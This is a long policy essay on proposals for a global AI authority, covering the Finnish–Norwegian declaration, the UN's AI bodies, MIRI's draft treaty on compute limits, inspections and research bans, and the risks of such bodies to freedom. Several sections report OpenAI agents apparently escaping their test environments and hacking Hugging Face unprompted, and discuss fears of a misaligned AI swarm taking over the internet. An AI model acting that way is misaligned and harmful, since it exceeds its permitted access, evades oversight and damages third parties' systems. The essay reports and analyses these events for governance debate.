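# A Global AI Authority and the Freedoms of States, Communities and Citizens

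## What a global AI authority would be, and where proposals stand

A global AI authority is an international body with binding power over the development of artificial intelligence (AI) in many or all countries. None exists as of December 2026, but governments, researchers and campaigners have proposed several versions. An authority able to stop a dangerous AI project in any country would also be able to coerce governments and citizens. If it could close a reckless laboratory over the host country's objections, it could probably also override that country's parliament, search its citizens' computers or shield its own officials from removal.

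People want such a body anyway because the dangers cross borders. Someone might misuse a powerful AI system to cause a catastrophe, or people might lose control of a system that acts on its own. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that governments may be unable to protect even their own citizens from either danger unless they cooperate with others.

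### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of them. The distinction affects what an authority is for. AGI would give whoever controls it an enormous supply of cheap skilled work, so the main problem is who controls it. A superintelligence might not be under anyone's control. Diplomats mostly speak instead of "frontier models", meaning the most capable models at a given moment.

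Most plans for limiting AI focus on compute, the computation used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations. One Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, can do roughly 10^15 of these a second in the number format usual for training. Ten thousand H100s working at 40% of that rate for 100 days would do about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Because data centres contain many types of chip, analysts often measure a cluster in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing capacity.

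Compute appeals to would-be regulators because chips, unlike algorithms, take up space and draw power. It is also concentrated in a few places. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) put the United States at about 75% of the world's AI compute capacity, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. On those figures, the United States and China together have about 90% of capacity, so an agreement that excluded both could cover a tenth at most.

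Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. For AI, it might involve inspectors counting chips, or records of what a data centre has been running. Without verification, a party can gain an advantage by secretly breaking a limit that others keep, so it is usually unclear whether a proposal would work if it is vague about verification.

Lock-in means that nobody can any longer remove or change a ruler, an institution or a set of values. It is worse than ordinary bad government, which people have often outlasted or overthrown. A global AI authority could become locked in without anyone having planned it. A body that can impose its decisions on every state is a de facto world government, even if no treaty gave it that role.

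### Four models

Proposals differ most in what they would allow the body to do. The weakest kind of body could publish technical standards, collect accident reports and convene governments, but it could not enter a laboratory uninvited or forbid anything. It would not strictly be a global AI authority, but most of the diplomacy of 2026 has been about bodies of roughly this kind. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, already does some of this work. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that in March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other AI products. Such standards are voluntary, but the head of another standards organisation told Stokel-Walker that they bring a company credibility, access to markets and easier finance. Whoever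 writes the benchmark also has considerable influence over which systems count as safe.

An inspectorate is an authority that sets limits on AI development and checks that others keep them. It might require owners to register large clusters, cap the compute used in a training run and send inspectors into data centres. The usual comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot itself punish anyone. An AI inspectorate could also be limited to reporting violations, or it could have the power to impose penalties, which would make it a very different institution even if its inspectors did the same work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation, has drafted an international agreement based on limits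 and inspections.

In a joint AI project, several governments build advanced AI together. Under the Paris Peace Forum's blueprint, for example, mid-sized economies, which it calls "AI bridge powers", would pool their compute, talent and data to develop competitive frontier models. Existing and planned EU computing centres would supply more than €20 billion of capacity. The aim is to avoid dependence on foreign systems, so for its members the project is a defence of sovereignty. A project like this binds nobody outside it. But if its members also agreed to stop everyone else from building the same thing, the project would hold a monopoly on the most capable AI. If it then turned against its members, it would already have the means to coerce them, which an inspectorate would first have to find.

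A federal organisation would combine these functions. A central body would write the rules, inspect compliance and perhaps run a joint project, while the member states kept defined powers. As in Germany or the United States, each level of government would have its own field, and neither could abolish the other. The advantage is that one organisation could deal with the whole problem, from setting a limit to offering a share in the benefits to countries that accept it. The drawback is that the organisation deciding how much AI others may have would also hold the most powerful AI, so much would depend on whether the division of powers survived the first serious quarrel.

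### Whose freedom is at stake

States are free to make their own laws and provide for their own security. Suppose a small country under constant cyberattack wants to train a defensive model larger than the global limit allows. If the authority refuses, the country has to rely on others for protection, and its voters cannot change the decision through their own elections.

Communities have the freedom to govern themselves and maintain their culture and language. Speakers of Sámi in northern Europe, for instance, might want a model trained on their own texts, under their own rules about who may use it. If only one authorised project may train large models, they have to rely on whatever Sámi-language support it provides. State consent is not enough to protect this freedom, because the governments in Oslo, Stockholm and Helsinki could all vote for the arrangement while the people it affects most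 opposed it.

Citizens have freedoms of privacy, property, inquiry and speech, and a political voice. If a graduate student discovered how to train a model with a tenth of the usual compute, the discovery could undermine every compute limit in force. An authority that took its job seriously would want to stop the student from publishing it, and might also want to read the student's files. The student would have no vote in choosing the officials who made those decisions.

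These freedoms can conflict. A government may invoke its sovereignty to protect its own surveillance of citizens, and an international body might in some cases be the citizens' best defence. Freedom would also be at risk without a global authority. UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued in November 2026 that power, which used to shift between countries, is now moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A global authority should therefore be compared with the concentrated power likely to exist without one.

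### The Finnish–Norwegian declaration

The closest governments have come to proposing a new institution is a short declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Finland's President Alexander Stubb and Norway's Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched it on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The declaration followed an incident in July, when a group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

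The signatories want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They call on UN members to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating" an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

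Some coverage overstated the declaration's careful wording. The Swiss site cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* described an institution that would set binding standards and carry out checks. The English text does not use the word "binding", and "enable verification" could mean anything from running inspections to publishing a manual for them. The text also doesn't specify the capability thresholds or what states should do after they have convened. It lists "mandatory" testing among the things companies should do, although only a government can make a test mandatory for a company's competitors. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* pointed out that the declaration is not binding and creates no agency.

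The two organisers have something somewhat more ambitious in mind. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, Stubb told Politico that he personally favoured a new IAEA-like body under the UN, but he left the form open to avoid putting off governments wary of the UN. The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. So the text itself describes a standard-setting and convening body that could grow into an inspectorate, as the organisers would like it to.

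Reports disagree about how many countries signed. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) and Infocom both give 22. The published text carried 22 names at its launch, but they represented 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the Commission. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), from the Finnish president's office, also counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. Besides the two organisers' countries, the 20 include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

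The absences matter more than the exact count. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia) signed at launch. Neither did Italy or Poland. By the Paris Peace Forum's figures, the United States and China alone hold about 90% of the compute that the proposed institution would be set up to monitor. Stubb said he hoped to build enough momentum to bring both of them in. The next day, at the General Assembly, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The United States and China have instead dealt with each other directly, through what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents.

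Some critics thought the approach was too slow. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, and that the EU and the United States could enforce laws they already have. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence. He welcomed the calls for coordination but wanted every country to start licensing AI companies immediately.

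### Paris and Bridgetown

France was not on the September list, but on 9 November President Emmanuel Macron's office published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also state that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of those risks alone, which reads as a polite refusal of a central authority. Unlike the September text, this one has companies among its signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms. It also quotes the French safety group CeSIA's objection that the text lacks teeth.

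Macron has since suggested how the Call might be enforced. In a video message on 23 November, he said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. That would put real pressure on companies, and national governments could apply it without any new international body.

Macron's message went to the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted. There Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Reports differ on how much he asked for. dpa-AFX quotes him asking member states "to begin discussions" on a framework, whereas the Romanian agency Mediafax's *Omenirea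 trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* quotes him asking them to develop one in the coming year. Starting talks within a year is plausible, but finishing a framework that the United States and China both accept would be much harder.

Guterres called for a framework for managing AI risk, not a global authority. He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He emphasized common terminology and assessments that countries can compare, and did not assume that one model would suit every country, as WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported. The summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies,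 said the framework should help each country develop its own means of assessing and managing risk.

Many of the governments present worried more about having too little capacity to act than about a distant body having too much power. Mediafax reports that, by Gill's figures, high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Barbados's Prime Minister Mia Mottley wanted every country to have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. This is a claim about the freedom of states, but firms and richer countries threaten that freedom at least as much as any future UN agency would.

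Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so the one-year timetable depends on his successor. He has said he will recommend that his successor give attention to the control of AI.

### What the UN's own bodies may do

The UN already has several bodies for AI, which can inform, convene and advise. According to a UN timeline, their mandate goes back to the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who assess the evidence and publish reports, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel cannot make a company hand over a model for testing or delay a release. It can still embarrass people through what it publishes. Its first thematic brief, published on the day of the Finnish–Norwegian declaration, included a detailed account of the Hugging Face hack.

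The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussion among governments and has no power to legislate. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet again in 2027. Anja Kaspersen of the engineers' association IEEE said a treaty before then would be "difficult". Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, described binding global frameworks as essentially out of reach in the current political climate.

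The same week in Geneva, the UN launched a third body, the AI for Good Global Commission, to widen access to AI and build trust in it. Its 40-plus members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese firm ZTE. It cannot make rules either. Its membership shows how an international body can leave people out well before it has any power over them. The commission had no members from civil society or academia, and critics objected in an open letter that states and companies should not shape AI governance by themselves.

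The Security Council is the UN organ that can compel states, by issuing binding orders and backing them with sanctions or force. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency, argued that frontier AI fell within the Council's remit because AI was making dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. If the other members agreed, the Council could in principle issue orders about AI without a new treaty. But the September meeting was only a briefing, and each permanent member, including the United States, can veto a resolution. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council at the meeting that talks between countries about AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

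## Why urgency pushes towards central power

The usual case for a global AI authority rests on urgency and has four steps. If one project anywhere could cause a catastrophe, limits have to apply everywhere. Rival powers do not trust each other, so inspectors have to see inside data centres instead of taking a government's word. Chips and know-how spread every year, so the body has to start soon. And AI moves fast, so a few people have to be able to decide quickly. Anyone who accepts all four steps ends up with an authority that is global, intrusive, hastily founded and run by a handful of people, which is roughly what its critics fear. But the steps rest on different premises, and some are much weaker than others.

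### Who is asking for haste

In early September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and accused it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes a response from Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said there was no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which means getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend. Much of the argument for urgency depends on how hard alignment is.

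Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

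His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the access an employee has, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as they could verify them. He hoped to gain a year or two for alignment research without halting the training of new models. In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and outlined legislation that would include speed limits on self-improvement. None of these measures needs a global authority. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself at all, given that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to list its shares. That doesn't make the danger less real, but it is a good reason not to let the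 companies control the pace.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, thinks pacing would do nothing about the risk of extinction. His article *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* calls on governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide while leaving other AI development alone. Countries would ban it at home, sign bilateral agreements, and use the West's control over chips to check on everyone else. Miotti says that this "does not mean a global regulator", only a coalition of strong countries that makes sure nobody else builds it. Countries outside the coalition might see little difference between the two. If the coalition could stop any state from building superintelligence, it would have the central power of a global AI authority without a charter limiting that power.

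Governments have so far responded with much less. In late September President Trump and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

### One project anywhere

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from MIRI, bases its case for worldwide coverage on how quickly other developers would catch up. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates cover the time needed to reach today's frontier, and the paper acknowledges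 that nobody knows how far that frontier is from superintelligence.

Holdouts matter this much only if superintelligence would be a disaster whoever built it. Scher and colleagues think it would, because developers are not on track to solve alignment in time. Amodei thinks that careful choices can make the risks very small, and that well-built AI would be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI. If he is right, a reckless project in some third country would be a serious problem, but better systems elsewhere might contain it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei asserts his view more than he argues for it, and that he has to believe it to justify Anthropic's strategy. The objection seems fair, and Hubinger's remark about the missing plan supports it, but the lack of a plan today is only moderate evidence that nobody will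 find one.

*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, disputes the danger. It argues that AI that could design a deadly virus could also design the vaccine, and that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity from existing threats than to destroy it. The benefits are real, but a vaccine doesn't help if people lose control of the AI that designed it. Scher and colleagues add that defenders may fall behind at first even if defence eventually wins, for example because they need time to secure every hospital and power grid.

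The case for central power also depends on the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at everything. Drastic measures are hard to object to when the risk is 10%, but if it were one in ten thousand, an authority able to coerce every state could easily be the greater danger.

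An agreement on AI can cover less of the world's compute when the danger is smaller. The United States and China hold most of that compute, so an agreement between them could prevent much ordinary misuse. But if the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, the small share of compute outside the agreement could be enough to build one.

### Intrusive checks

In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Lord Hunt recalls that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Such an offer is of little use unless the parties can check on one another. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They also say that, with current technology, inspectors need physical access to chips to know how the owners are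 using them.

In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) agree that trust is scarce. Singer also calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Intrusive inspection might therefore be necessary but insufficient. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei considers a full global pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

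Mistrust justifies inspections more strongly than it justifies a central inspectorate. Under their 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's sites without an international agency. The MIRI draft also supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance. A central inspectorate would most help countries like Kenya or Norway, which could not send their own teams into Chinese and American data centres and would otherwise have to rely on what the two powers told them.

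In Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo proposes that the law require AI researchers to post information about their training runs in a public database, so that academics, auditors and rival companies could watch in real time. The great attraction of this proposal is that it would spread the power to watch very widely, but a secret project would not post its information in the database.

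How intrusive the checks have to be depends mostly on the state of the technology. If chips could prove what they had been running without revealing the owner's code, inspectors would need to see much less, even if people thought superintelligence was just as dangerous. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on such tools so that countries that distrust each other could still reach agreements.

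### Starting soon

Miotti argued for an early start in a June essay for the online magazine Persuasion. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, Nvidia designs most of them, and one Dutch company builds the lithography machines needed to make them. The largest data centres use as much power as a small city, so analysts can find them in satellite images. Miotti warns that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could shrink until monitoring becomes impossible.

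Scher and colleagues report that better algorithms have cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability roughly threefold each year. If that continued for ten years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 59,000. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would then take about 1.7 × 10^21, which a single H100 running at 40% of full speed could do in seven weeks. No inspectorate could keep track of every machine that powerful, and Scher and colleagues say it would be wrong to monitor people's home computers even if it were possible, so their draft restricts research as well as chips. The trend may not last ten years, and it was measured in a period when researchers were free to run large experiments.

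Amodei draws nearly the opposite lesson about timing. According to The Indian Express, he thinks widening the American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits with China later. In the meantime, the two countries could start with narrow deals, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons. This plan depends on the US widening its lead, but NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that China has kept narrowing the gap despite export controls. If that continues, waiting would leave Washington with less leverage and inspectors with more chips to find.

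Fist and colleagues would prepare now and slow AI development only if it passed a danger threshold. They are not sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, and they want to avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. Scher and colleagues respond to such plans by arguing that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so developers might cross the threshold before anyone could see it. This objection is reasonable, but it supports cautious limits more than it supports a powerful institution. Delay clearly makes the chips harder to find, which is a strong argument for registering them early but a much weaker one for quickly creating a body that can punish states.

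### Few deciders

The MIRI draft would put an executive council in charge of the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues point out that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent to changes. But not every decision is urgent. Someone may have to stop a runaway training run within hours, but revising the compute limit can take longer, and revising the founding treaty longer still. Amodei's 6 to 12 months would be very little time to negotiate a treaty, but plenty for a committee of 30 countries to vote.

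Even a small council may be slow. If both members have to agree, either can block any decision, and these two already disagree about whether there is an emergency. Leicht and Singer report that Beijing dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering", though Singer thinks its position may change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Trump has shown no interest in slowing down either.

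A small council disadvantages everyone it leaves out. Writing from New Delhi, Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that other countries could lose influence over the rules if the two powers set the pace. Of the four steps, the one from fast AI to few decision-makers looks the weakest. It holds for emergencies, and perhaps for routine limits if capabilities start to jump from week to week, but the founders of an authority could easily use it to justify leaving decisions to a small group merely because that is more convenient.

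### Accepting the cost, or denying it

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would put freedom at some risk, because someone could abuse its central control of AI infrastructure, its monitoring of training runs and its tracking of researchers. But they think the present course is far worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence first, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. To limit the agreement's dangers, they suggest multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency.

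The comparison is the right one to make, but the figure of one to ten people is a guess. It applies only if someone manages to align a superintelligence, which the authors think is unlikely. They see extinction as the main alternative to the agreement, so by their own reasoning, their reply gives too much weight to the threat of a small group of rulers. A reader who is more optimistic about alignment should take that threat more seriously, but would also have less reason to want a halt that might last for decades.

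Rufo Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, rejects the idea of a trade-off. The coalition is named after a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear energy. Its founding text, the Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, denies that freedom, democracy and safety are in a "zero-sum game". The coalition wants a global federation based on subsidiarity, where the higher level acts only when lower levels cannot do the job. It expects careful constitutional design and more trustworthy computing to increase all three at once, and cites the US federal constitution of 1787 as proof that this is possible.

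A well-designed federation could well leave people both safer and freer than an unregulated AI race would. But its members would still have to decide whether inspectors may read a researcher's messages, a choice in which more safety would often mean less privacy.

### The example of 1787

The thirteen American states already had elected legislatures before the constitution, which Guerreschi's group credits with turning "Wild West" states into liberal democracies. They had also belonged to a common confederation since 1781 and shared a legal tradition, and most of their politicians spoke the same language and had fought a war on the same side. The countries that would have to found a global AI authority have far less in common.

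The gain in freedom also went to only some of the population. The first census, in 1790, counted nearly 700,000 enslaved people among 3.9 million inhabitants. They could not vote, but three fifths of them counted towards their states' seats in Congress, which gave slaveholding states more power. Almost all women, most Native Americans and many men without property could not vote either. A global authority could repeat the pattern if governments received votes for people they don't allow to vote.

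The drafting was fast partly because it was closed: fifty-five delegates met in secret and finished in under four months. Guerreschi's group, by contrast, wants an open process with wide participation. Ratifying the constitution took longer. It needed nine states to take effect, and the ninth ratified in June 1788, nine months after the delegates signed. Rhode Island, the last of the thirteen, ratified in May 1790, only after the US Senate had voted to cut off trade with it. The union could start with nine states because Rhode Island posed no threat by staying out. An AI authority that started without the United States or China would lack the two countries it most needed to cover.

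The delay also did some good. Critics objected that the constitution had no bill of rights, and several states ratified while asking for amendments. The first ten came into force in December 1791, more than four years after the signing. So the protections people now most associate with American freedom came from opponents who had time to object. By contrast, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, has given the US Congress "maybe a year" to act on AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

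An outside threat helped the thirteen states unite. British troops still held forts on American soil, and Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American ships. On AI, the American and Chinese governments each see the other as the most obvious foreign threat. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a superintelligence. If the leaders of both countries came to believe this, superintelligence could become the common threat that helps them unite, but in late 2026 neither government acts as if it believes this.

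### Settling the terms later

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar favour starting with a temporary arrangement if the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. The member governments would put a time limit on the first rules and bind themselves to renegotiate after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that designing a good world government is very hard, and that people will do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. Their conclusions, which they call "weakly held", are about a joint AI project rather than an inspectorate.

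An agreement to renegotiate later fits the American experience of amending a constitution soon after adopting it. It would let governments move quickly without claiming to have solved every problem. But MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that a project with superintelligence might be able to disarm every other military and stop anyone else from building a rival system. Outsiders could not make such a project keep its promise to renegotiate, and its leaders would also control the AI that was supposed to advise on the new constitution. MacAskill and Hadshar's main protection is to have several governments share control, so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian, but that fails if all of them prefer to stay in power. A temporary inspectorate would be safer, at least if it had no advanced AI of its own, because its members could still cut off its money or turn its inspectors away.

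## What inspections and research bans would demand of states, firms and people

The most detailed plan for an inspectorate is the draft agreement that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. Scher and colleagues give figures for almost everything in its fifteen articles, so readers can work out what it would mean for a particular company or researcher. The chip rules are strict but resemble those many countries already impose on nuclear plants. The research rules go much further, because they limit what people may study, teach and publish, and enforcing them would require monitoring people as well as machines.

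### Limits on training and chips

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The upper limit is low enough that, by Scher and colleagues' count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

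To make secret training harder, the draft would also require any group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared facility. Governments would declare these facilities to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's staff of experts and inspectors, and would have 120 days to find, register and move the clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, so the owner of an undeclared cluster just under the limit could hardly complete a banned run.

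Very few individuals own enough chips to reach the agreement's limit, but MIRI's *Summary* compares that limit to the cluster at a well-funded university lab. Large companies could keep their data centres where they are and let inspectors in. A lab with 30 chips would probably have to ship them to someone else's building and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues don't consider this especially burdensome, since many people already rent cloud computing.

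The main protection for property is that the chips stay in private hands, but ownership would be restricted. Owners would need permission and 14 days' notice to move chips, even within the same country, and could not scrap a broken chip without supervision. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The commentary on the draft suggests that the United States could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes, which requires compensation, but the articles themselves do not promise owners any compensation.

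An appendix to the draft gives a slower and more believable timetable than 120 days. Governments would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the smallest would take two years. Satellites can spot a very large data centre, but 20 H100s draw only about 14 kilowatts, so finding them means checking sales records, questioning technicians and perhaps running sting operations against chip traders. A lower limit would therefore make the search more intrusive for people who have done nothing wrong.

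Inside a declared facility, the technical body could use resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and devices on the chips themselves, including a remote off switch. Governments already watch some private businesses this closely. As Scher and colleagues point out, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and American meat producers cannot slaughter animals without a government inspector present. But a data centre, unlike a reactor, may hold other people's medical records or business plans. Under the draft, governments would keep AI chips apart from other computers where they can, which would help protect such data. The draft also allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sites that matter for national security, so armies and intelligence agencies could have more privacy than hospitals. Scher and colleagues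 acknowledge that other members might see such differences as unfair.

### One training run

Suppose Kenya has joined the agreement and a company in Nairobi wants to train a language model for East Africa. The model will have 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It will learn from 2 trillion tokens (fragments of words), mostly English but with as much Swahili as the company can find. Training takes roughly six operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the run needs about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. This is about eight times the approval threshold and a twelfth of the ban threshold. The company's 256 H100s, worth about $8 million at 2025 prices, could complete it in ten days.

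The chips are already in a declared facility. Before the run starts, the Kenyan government must report it to the technical body and provide all the code, all the training data and an estimate of the compute. The body's staff may examine the material under supervision, either on site or through a secure connection. Where the data are sensitive, a log records who looked at what, which helps to trace leaks, and the staff may not copy or disclose anything without authority. These rules protect the company's trade secrets and the privacy of people whose records are in the data, but inspectors may still remember the methods they see.

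The inspectors then check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Suppose the company has invented a better way to split Swahili words into tokens, because the usual methods, built mainly for English, break them into too many pieces. The company would have to delay the run until the technical body added the new method to the list, or use an older method that serves its customers less well. The list is meant to expose banned research, but it would also delay harmless improvements.

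An American and a Chinese inspector, both present in the facility, must then approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes, and the draft doesn't require them to give reasons or answer by a set date. American and Chinese companies sell language models in Kenya, so both inspectors represent countries with a commercial interest in the decision. The Nairobi company cannot appeal. Its government could raise a dispute, but it would go to the Executive Council, and so back to the United States and China.

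If both inspectors sign, the run begins. The company has to hand over copies of the partly trained model on request, and it can make only small changes to the procedure, which the technical body must have approved in advance. If the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour, the technical body can order a pause until it considers the run safe. It can also pause a whole class of runs, so an alarming result in Toronto could stop a run in Nairobi. Once training ends, it may require tests of the finished model. Other governments would not get access to the model without the owner's permission, but they could learn which tests the staff ran and perhaps see a summary of the results.

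Some projects could avoid most of these restrictions, because the technical body may make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving cars, medical technology and other work its director considers safe. Such projects might be allowed to exceed the upper limit under supervision, or start with a presumption in their favour. A general language model for East Africa doesn't obviously qualify.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would be less burdensome for the company. It has the same FLOP limits, but an international agency makes the decision, and a run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes, though a government can appeal against excessive delay. It also keeps information about a declared run to itself unless it finds a violation. Under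 the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body shares everything it receives with the United States and China, which check it separately because they distrust each other, so the Nairobi company would lose some of its secrecy.

### What nobody may study

The draft restricts four kinds of research. The first three are better methods of making AI chips, designs for faster or more efficient chips, and ways of training AI on scattered machines outside the monitored sites. The fourth and broadest covers improvements in training general-purpose AI that would bring it significantly closer to superintelligence or drastically cut the compute it needs. A division of the technical body, with a representative from each member state, would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would have to monitor, and banned research, which they would have to prevent. Members also could not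 allow anyone to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research.

A research ban would limit freedom of inquiry, and the wording of a definition could decide whether thousands of people may continue their work. The draft protects this freedom mainly by trying to keep the ban narrow. It permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as the work doesn't advance general abilities, and researchers can ask the division where the boundary lies. The sister text is less careful and restricts any improvement in the methods behind frontier models that would make AI even slightly more capable or efficient, along with all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

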